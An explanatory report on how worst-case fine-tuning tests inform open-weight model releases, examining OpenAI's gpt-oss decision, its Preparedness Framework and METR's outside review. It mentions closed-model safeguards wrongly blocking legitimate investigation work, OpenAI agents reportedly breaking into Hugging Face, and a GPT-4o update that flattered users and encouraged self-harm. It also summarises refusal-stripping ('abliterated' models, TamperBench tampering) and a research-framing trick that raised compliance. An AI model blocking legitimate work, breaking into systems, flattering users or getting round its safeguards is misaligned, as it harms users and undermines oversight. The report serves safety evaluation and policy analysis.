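# How worst-case fine-tuning results feed into decisions to release open-weight AI models

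## What worst-case fine-tuning tests tell a developer before weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that store what the model has learned. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral, Meta and OpenAI have all published weights. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls, and users reach the models through an app or an API, which lets other software send them requests.

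Before releasing a model's weights, some developers fine-tune a copy (train it further, usually on a narrower set of material) to make it as dangerous as they can, then measure what it can do. This test, called worst-case fine-tuning, is meant to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with the weights.

Withholding weights also has drawbacks. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on closed models wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

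### Why publication is final

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: update the safety filters, revoke a customer's access, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or switch the system off. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to their copies.

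*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b in the same way. That model is the larger of two open-weight models it published in August 2025, and it had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already have. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional because a developer can release a closed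 model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards.

People who download a model's weights can also bypass or remove its safeguards. When a provider hosts a model, it can screen requests and answers with filters, which are separate programs running on its own machines. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but downloaders can leave them off. Developers train refusals into the weights themselves, so refusals come with the download, but further training can remove them.

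*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they complied with harmful requests, and counted only those that stayed within 10 percent of their original score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At least one modification pushed the harm score above 0.74 for every model, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

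Those models are small by today's standards, and removal is harder, though still possible, in larger ones. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but cautions that stripping a model of that size can damage its performance. Users also don't have to do the work themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", slang for a model stripped of its refusals.

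### Why the shipped model's score is only a floor

A safety test examines one particular version of a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a case in which a model *A* passes its evaluation, people derive versions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ from it, and some of those versions would have failed, but no mechanism exists for evaluating them before someone uses them.

The relevant measure for a release decision is the highest dangerous capability among all the versions that somebody could make from the published weights with the skill, data and money they have. The shipped model is one of those versions, so its score cannot exceed that maximum and may be far below it. This is why people in the field call a test of the shipped model a lower bound. Tse and colleagues make the same point when they advise developers to reason about a distribution of possible variants.

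The size of the collection depends on who modifies the model. Tse and colleagues sort these people into ordinary users who change nothing, skilled developers with one machine, professional engineering teams, and well-resourced actors whose money and expertise match the developer's own. Testing only against the kind of person one fears would be a mistake, because a novice who cannot retrain a large model can download one that a professional team has retrained.

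People can do more with a model after its release, even though the released weights don't change, because they build better tools around it, assemble new training data, and find cheap ways to get more out of it. Casper and colleagues cite work in which training on a small number of examples, together with longer reasoning, raised a model well above its advertised capabilities. They also describe a model whose developers had filtered material on biological threats out of its training data, but which could still answer questions on the subject when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. A developer who tests such a model without documents or web access will underestimate its capabilities.

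### Three test conditions

Developers can test the model as they plan to release it, a refusal-suppressed variant (a copy altered to stop refusing harmful requests, with no added training in a dangerous field), or a copy trained further in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. Each test measures something different, and a lot of confusion in public debate comes from mistaking one kind of result for another.

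Testing a model as released shows what ordinary users will get and whether the safety training works on people who make no effort to defeat it. It cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss as released scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. Such tests are also an unreliable measure of a model's willingness to help, which can depend on the reason the user gives. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which the organisation Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Changing the stated reason from causing harm to doing research, while keeping the technical content of the request the same, raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent.

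Suppressing a model's refusals lets testers measure what it already knows without refusals getting in the way. Two of the models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot had been altered this way, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Compliance is a poor guide to danger, though, because the alteration can damage the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost capability, some altered models looked very harmful by the compliance measure but had lost much of the competence that would make their help useful. A low capability score can also understate the danger if clumsy testers damaged abilities that a more careful attacker would have preserved. Testers can check for damage by running the same general benchmarks before and after the alteration. If the shipped model hardly ever refuses the test tasks, suppressing refusals will add little.

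This condition also doesn't measure what further training could add. To measure that, a developer has to train a copy of the model in the dangerous field, normally with tools such as a web browser or a terminal. OpenAI calls its version, which covers both removing refusals and training in the field, malicious fine-tuning. Of the conditions here, it comes closest to the maximum described above and costs the most.

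The result of a worst-case fine-tuning test is still an estimate. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on worst-case behaviour, but that bound holds only against attackers weaker than the testers. For attackers with better data or more patience, the score is a lower bound, though a higher one than tests without tampering give. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that their tools were basic, and that an attacker who put back the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data might gain capabilities they did not measure. Most of their tests also used harmless stand-ins for steps towards a weapon or an attack, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the harm.

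The worst-case estimate depends so much on the assumed attacker that Zhang wants developers to describe that attacker in writing before testing starts, much as medical researchers register the analysis plan for a trial. The profile he proposes covers technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Outsiders could then see which attacker the estimate assumes, though the estimate could still be wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analysis under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for assessing open weights, but lists how to estimate the worst case rigorously as an open question.

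A high score from a fine-tuned copy of a model is strong evidence of a capability, because the testers have seen the copy demonstrate it. A low score is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model lacks the capability or that the testers weren't skilled enough to bring it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

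Few developers publish such results. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a 2026 study for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. They checked each family against four evaluation practices that they think open release calls for, and found that one family met all four and most met none.

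### From a score to a decision

The developer first has to choose what to compare the score with. It may use an absolute threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its own policy requires safeguards or forbids release, regardless of what other models can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Zhang describes the published policies with such thresholds as nested if-then commitments, in which crossing a level triggers a measure the company chose in advance. Test results are percentages, so someone has to judge whether a given score means the model could do what the threshold describes.

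The developer may instead ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible. To estimate it, the developer compares the model's score with the scores of models that an attacker could use today. Zhang warns that this comparison needs a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel call it a moving target, because the set of existing models changes with every release. A developer can use both comparisons at once.

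A developer may want a safety margin between the measured risk and the unacceptable level to allow for testing error and attackers' later improvements. Tse and colleagues argue, without saying by how much, that the threshold for unacceptable risk should be lower for open weights than for a hosted model of the same ability, because account bans and filters reduce some of the risk from a hosted model but can't be relied on once the weights are public.

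In most companies with a formal process, an internal body such as a risk committee or a safety review board makes the release decision, and the test score is one of several documents it considers. Wallace and colleagues say that their results do not settle the risk level of gpt-oss, which OpenAI determines in a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. That leaves a lot of room for discretion, and Petropoulos and colleagues objected after the gpt-oss release that such decisions rested solely on developers' own judgement, with no shared standards to guide them.

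If a hosted model gets a worrying result, the developer can tighten filters, check customers' identities or limit access. None of this is possible once the weights are public, so the body deciding on release has few options. Tse and colleagues sort them into coloured zones. A model is green, and its full weights can be released, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the base model and for the uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions that others might make. A yellow model can be released only in restricted form or in stages. For a red model, the developer suspends release and evaluates again. The scheme is a proposal, and one of its two sponsors is in the business of publishing open weights, but it usefully makes the green rating depend on the modified versions too.

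Staged release means widening access in steps, for example from vetted testers to a monitored API to downloadable weights. Z.AI says it did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, starting with vetted security partners, then opening broader access and an API, and publishing the weights after it had finished its safety evaluations. Until the weights are published, the developer can reverse each step and watch how people use the model. This doesn't quite tell the developer what it needs to know, because the worry is about people modifying the model. It can learn more by letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would then usually want to leave the customers' training data unrestricted, to observe realistic misuse while it can still shut off access.

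The developer can also alter the model and test again. The most durable method that Casper and colleagues describe is to filter hazardous material out of the data before the main training run, so a developer who discovers a problem at the end of that run may have to start it over. Defences added afterwards are cheaper but weaker. When outsiders attack them, the best have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile training, and even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If a bad result comes shortly before a planned launch, the developer's most dependable choices are therefore to delay the release or not release the weights at all.

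If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, Tse and colleagues suggest only measures that people other than the developer can take. Sites that host models can check who is downloading them and remove any dangerous derivatives they find, and defenders can prepare for the copies that remain.

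## OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025. On the same day, it published the results of its malicious fine-tuning (MFT) tests on the larger model and said that these results had contributed to its decision to release the models. Outsiders can therefore consider whether the results support that decision.

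### Two delays before the release

OpenAI announced the project in April 2025 and planned to release the model before the end of June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 10 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model would come "later this summer but not June". He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" and needed a bit longer, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model — but promises something amazing* (2025). BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* noted that Altman never explained what the team had done.

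Altman announced a second delay on Friday 11 July, with the launch due the following week, this time for safety reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that he wanted more time for safety testing, especially in "high-risk areas", and did not know how long it would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI could not retire the model later as it retires hosted ones. Altman did not say that any test had gone badly, so the announcement alone does not establish that a finding caused the delay.

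The release followed 25 days later. Altman told Fortune (2025) that he wanted "to get AI into the hands of the most people possible".

### What a High rating would have meant

OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its models under a policy called the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The version that applied to gpt-oss dates from April 2025. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat.

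A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice more help than they could have got with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice here means anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Because the baseline year is fixed, such a model is High even if other AI models now give the same help.

In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April revision, calls this threshold vague and objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work.

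Under its own policy, OpenAI may deploy a model rated High only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The policy's examples of safeguards against malicious users are refusals that withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get round them), monitoring that catches misuse early, and limiting access to trusted people. None of these would hold for published weights, so a High rating would have left OpenAI almost no way to publish them under the policy.

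The only possible exception to this is a clause on marginal risk, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is hard with published weights. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss because it rated the model below High.

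A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes that rating. Staff first run automated tests. Most of these have an indicative threshold, which is a score OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a given level. SAG considers the scores but isn't bound by them. It can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject SAG's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

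Under the framework, testers should also approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model, including by fine-tuning it if OpenAI will release the weights. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one it has already rated below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have risen significantly. The rating of gpt-oss could therefore cover later open-weight models that OpenAI builds from it.

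### Why OpenAI fine-tuned for biology and cybersecurity only

OpenAI first tested the version of gpt-oss-120b it planned to release and found it below the indicative thresholds in all three fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company then made MFT copies for biology and cybersecurity because it saw a plausible chance that further training could raise the model to High in those two fields.

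Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the MFT tests, say they left out self-improvement partly because the model was not close to High in that category. High means being as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. The model had also been trained extensively on software and research tasks, so they expected more training to add little. They still ran the relevant benchmarks on the released model and on a refusal-suppressed variant. On a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI staff, gpt-oss scored two percentage points below o4-mini, which OpenAI hosts.

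On this evidence the omission looks reasonable. The cybersecurity results also support the assumption behind it, since gpt-oss already had extensive general training in using tools on its own and extra hacking practice barely raised its scores. But nobody tested the assumption for self-improvement. The threshold is also poorly suited to open weights, because it measures how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers and gives little indication of what outsiders could do with it.

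### How OpenAI made the dangerous copies

OpenAI trained gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever earns a reward. It rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero. For biology, it also trained the model to use a web browser and answer biology questions. For cybersecurity, it had the model practise hacking exercises in a terminal. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the fine-tuned versions.

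### The biology results

OpenAI compared the biology copy with human experts, three open-weight models, and o3, a stronger model that it offered only through its own services. The open-weight models were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

The main comparison used four benchmarks. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that people usually gain only by working in the field. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions, each about how to fix a mistake in a published laboratory procedure. TroubleshootingBench has similar questions about 52 unpublished procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories.

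| Benchmark | Expert score | MFT gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | about 20% | above | below | within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (most common expert answer) | between the two | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 42% (median), 54% (80th percentile) | below both | below | slightly above R1-0528 |
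| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below | below | significantly above all three |

The comparisons with other models come from Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI tested the release version for the model card, where o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge too. The expert scores come from small groups: 19 scientists with doctorates for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench.

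The fine-tuned copy could supply written knowledge but was much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI noticed this weakness early and added training material to address it, but the copy still fell short of the experts. In the model card, OpenAI cites this shortfall as a reason for not rating the model High. It adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that depends on sight.

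SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the MFT copies did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also gave the copy design tasks and had people probe it by hand. Based on all this work, SecureBio judged the copy below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

In explaining the cybersecurity results, Wallace and colleagues mention that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. An attacker who suppressed the refusals and gave the model a good browsing tool might therefore get much of the benefit without the specialist data or large budget that OpenAI assumed.

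### The cybersecurity results

OpenAI tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It kept professional-level challenges out of the training to use them as a test, and counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The MFT copy scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the MFT copy scored three percentage points below o3.

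A harder set of five exercises required the model to carry out a whole operation inside a simulated network. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored zero. These scores can't rank the models against each other, but they are evidence against a High rating because the researchers would expect a human professional to complete all five exercises.

Fine-tuning had fewer ways to help in cybersecurity than in biology. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so suppressing refusals could not help. The fine-tuned copy did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4 percent. Wallace and colleagues trace most of the failures to general faults, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

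The researchers also tried other ways of raising the scores, but none added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 percent of them. A well-funded group searching its own copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

### From o3 to the release

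Wallace and colleagues and the model card reason roughly as follows:

1. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored below o3.
2. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in biology and cybersecurity.
3. So gpt-oss would stay below High even if a capable attacker retrained it.
4. Other open-weight models already came close to gpt-oss on biology tests.
5. So publishing gpt-oss would add little to the risk.

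The argument also needs an unstated premise, that OpenAI may publish a model if it is below High and adds little.

The fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss generally scored below o3, but in biology it was only slightly below or about level. It scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and about the same on SecureBio's tests, and some of the confidence intervals were several points wide. The comparison favored gpt-oss, because OpenAI gave it extra biology training and only suppressed o3's refusals.

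The case for release depends more on the rating of o3, which outsiders have less evidence to check. OpenAI made that judgement itself and has not published the scores that would make a model High. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the test methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. METR considered four biology tests, and o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of them except ProtocolQA. Placing gpt-oss slightly below o3 therefore gives little evidence of a safety margin.

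OpenAI could also have corrected a mistake in its rating of o3, because it still controlled the model. It nevertheless used that rating to support releasing gpt-oss, which it could not take back.

On 17 July 2025, six days after Altman announced the second gpt-oss delay, OpenAI published the system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks by itself with a browser and a terminal. OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry. It wrote that this was a precaution and that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Wallace and colleagues mention the decision as a reason why testing gpt-oss in biology was especially important, but they compare gpt-oss with o3, not ChatGPT agent.

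Comparing gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI rated below High, was more informative than comparing it with ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High. Showing that a model is below the High threshold requires a comparison with another model below it, since a model could score lower than ChatGPT agent and still be High. Comparing gpt-oss with both would have been better, because it would have shown which one it was closer to.

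The harder problem is that OpenAI was less cautious with gpt-oss than with ChatGPT agent. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted model, as High without definitive evidence that it was. In August it released the weights of gpt-oss based on a comparison with o3. Releasing weights is irreversible, so one would expect it to call for more caution. Wallace and colleagues describe o3 as below High but do not explain why the precaution taken with ChatGPT agent should not extend to o3, or to a model that nearly matches it.

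Some of the evidence doesn't depend on o3. The copy fine-tuned for biology scored below experts on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, and the copy fine-tuned for cybersecurity could not complete any simulated attack unaided. The cybersecurity evidence is strong, because gpt-oss lacked basic skills that a model at the High level would need. The biology evidence is weaker, because the High level there is about helping novices, and a model may help a novice a great deal while still being worse than an expert.

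The claim about attackers depends on how well OpenAI imitated one, and the Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues offer one reason to think that attackers would gain little by training the model on more biology material. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half when it first trained gpt-oss, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. The comparison doesn't cover the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out entirely.

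### A small addition to biological risk

After rating gpt-oss below High, OpenAI also compared it with other open-weight models, which it was not obliged to do. It made the comparison because it planned to publish the weights, and asked whether the release would "significantly advance the frontier" of biological capability in open models. In the model card, OpenAI concludes that it would not.

Wallace and colleagues are less categorical, writing that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". Their MFT copy was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, and on TroubleshootingBench even the original gpt-oss beat all three models it was compared with by a statistically significant margin. The two statements about the release are compatible only because the first includes the word "significantly", and OpenAI did not say how large an advance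 would count as significant.

Some of the apparent gain comes from how the tests were set up. OpenAI ran the other open-weight models without malicious fine-tuning and, in most tests, without a browser. An attacker could improve those models too, so the real gap is probably smaller than the scores suggest. This is a good argument for OpenAI's conclusion, though a direct test would have been better. OpenAI says it could not fine-tune every rival model.

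The timing of other companies' releases also mattered. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than the MFT copy. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work, and OpenAI found them competitive with the copy. SecureBio had already finished its analysis and did not test them. Gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had published it in June, as it first intended.

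Two models with equal scores can differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. Wallace and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out how easy each model is to fine-tune and run. They didn't compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models in cybersecurity, so the claim that other models were already close to it applies only to biology.

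A small addition to what existing open-weight models can do matters more the closer gpt-oss is to the High threshold, so the comparison with those models isn't enough to justify release on its own. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach High or Critical levels without any one of them being a clear jump, and they say developers should therefore consider absolute risk. But their measure of absolute risk in biology relies heavily on o3, which was itself close to High.

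### How much the tests decided

OpenAI's researchers wrote that the findings "contributed to our decision to openly release gpt-oss", which shows that they regarded the tests as one reason for the release. SAG's conclusion gives their statement some support, since the group reviewed the MFT tests before rating the model below High.

The phrase does not establish how much the tests affected the decision or whether a worse result would have stopped the release. OpenAI had announced in April, before it had these results, that it planned to publish an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues do not describe how the company weighed a small increase in biological capability against the benefits of publishing. They also do not say whether the comparison with o3 mattered more than the one with other open-weight models.

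If worst-case fine-tuning had led OpenAI to rate gpt-oss High under its Preparedness Framework, that rating should have blocked the release, because the framework required safeguards for High models that OpenAI could not have attached to published weights. Since gpt-oss did not get that rating, its release can't show whether OpenAI would have followed the rule.

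## The outside review of the gpt-oss tests

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its malicious fine-tuning methods: METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who studies how AI agents can hack software. METR published its account of the review on 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. By then OpenAI had acted on most of METR's urgent recommendations but had not told METR which results would have led it to rate gpt-oss High.

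### What OpenAI asked METR to review

OpenAI wanted to know whether its experiments could establish if an attacker might fine-tune gpt-oss-120b past the High thresholds in biology or cybersecurity. It gave METR an early draft of the paper by Wallace and colleagues, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a fine-tuned copy of o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned the researchers for an hour. OpenAI took their recommendations into account when it later ran its experiments on gpt-oss.

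OpenAI required each of the reviewers' recommendations to improve elicitation or add a test, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That was enough time to add training data or repair a benchmark, but not to run a study in which novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model, which would give more direct evidence about the High threshold in biology. METR did not assess the overall capabilities of gpt-oss or the merits of releasing its weights, so its participation was not an endorsement of the release.

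OpenAI also decided which attacker the review would consider. It did not ask METR whether someone with more resources than Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker would have could make gpt-oss more dangerous, deliberately or by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to develop further.

Such a start-up might mean no harm, but an attacker could download its model and start with those added abilities without paying for the retraining. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training a model for ordinary science can also give it dangerous abilities, but they tested only what their assumed attacker could afford. This is a serious omission for an open-weight model, because people can keep building on each other's versions for as long as copies exist.

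METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under these contracts, assessors need written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on what they find.

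In the same post, OpenAI says it wanted a review of its methods instead of independent tests because worst-case fine-tuning on this scale takes infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. It thought outsiders who repeated the work would probably learn little about the worst case. This is a good reason not to ask METR to train its own dangerous copy, but it doesn't explain why METR could not test the copies OpenAI had already trained, as SecureBio did in biology. OpenAI reported no comparable outside tests in cybersecurity.

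### What OpenAI changed

METR made 17 recommendations and classified six as high-urgency. It later compared them with the published paper and counted how many OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | All | High-urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

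According to METR, OpenAI reported adopting 9 of the 17 recommendations. The difference of one probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which OpenAI lists as implemented but METR considers only partly addressed.

In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers together, with no separate figure for METR. It says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked high-urgency. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers alone made only five, but six of the high-urgency recommendations are not in METR's count. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or recorded their urgency differently. Neither organisation published a full list that would explain the difference.

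Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can fix mistakes in published laboratory procedures. METR focused on it because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests METR considered, but not on this one. If a model had to match experts on all four to count as High, a fault in ProtocolQA could change the rating of o3 or of any model compared with it.

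METR asked for robustness checks on the benchmark. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models, which then looked less dangerous. OpenAI also checked that gpt-oss never refused the questions, since a refusal would have looked like a lack of knowledge. It added TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures that a model could not have memorised or found online.

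The reviewers also recommended fine-tuning gpt-oss on biology material closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into real laboratory procedures and trained the dangerous copy to find them. This training targeted the copy's weakest skill, so its low score is better evidence of a real limitation than a low score without such training.

METR also wanted to see how scores changed with more computing power per question. On the Tacit Knowledge benchmark, Wallace and colleagues had several copies of the model answer each question independently and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not raise the score, so an attacker could not have gotten better answers by paying for more copies. The result doesn't cover other ways of spending the money.

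OpenAI turned down three recommendations that reviewers had marked high-urgency. One was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the benchmark gave a unique safety signal and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Another was to rerun every test with a method that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI had already tried something similar on some tests and expected little further gain. The third was to compare how refusals affected the scores of open and closed models. OpenAI thought this would add little because its closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks.

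### The thresholds OpenAI did not share

METR considers one high-urgency recommendation only partly addressed. The recommendation was that OpenAI set out clear criteria for rating a model High and justify them, including the use of ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. On the criteria, it said only that it decides through a "holistic process".

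METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the paper, and OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them, or how it had registered them. METR acknowledges that a holistic decision is consistent with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines High in words in the framework, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not discuss the details of the tests.

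OpenAI's two answers are compatible, because it may have written down certain scores in advance and then treated them as one consideration among several. But pre-registration is meant to stop people from moving the threshold after they see the result. Outsiders can rely on it only if someone other than the developer has a dated copy.

OpenAI's approval of METR's account also affected the discussion of how OpenAI responded on the criteria. METR had originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft there, but OpenAI asked it to remove the reference because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. Readers therefore know that the two versions differed in a way relevant to the criteria, but not what the differences were.

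Suppose, for example, that the median expert scores 42 percent on a benchmark, an expert at the 80th percentile scores 54 percent, and a fine-tuned model scores 48 percent. A developer that decided beforehand to rate a model High once it passes the median expert should withhold the weights, while one that chose the 80th percentile may publish them. A third developer might start with the median and switch to the 80th percentile after seeing the model's score. If the second and third developers publish the score and say the model is below High, but don't disclose the threshold, their reports will be identical, and an outsider can't tell which of them followed its own rule.

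The fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss scored below both expert figures on ProtocolQA, so it fell short of experts whichever figure is used. The larger uncertainty is how OpenAI combines its benchmark results. The copy beat experts on some tests but not on others. It would be below High if a model had to match experts on every test, but might not be if matching them on half the tests was enough. OpenAI calls ProtocolQA "a required component of the assessment", which may mean that a model has to do well on it to be rated High, or only that staff have to run it.

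OpenAI does publish one indicative threshold, 36.4 percent on TroubleshootingBench, which is the 80th-percentile expert score. It does not say what would follow if a model passed that threshold and failed on ProtocolQA. Its documents also describe the 54 percent baseline on ProtocolQA in two ways, as the 80th-percentile expert score in the paper by Wallace and colleagues and as the consensus of the experts in the model card.

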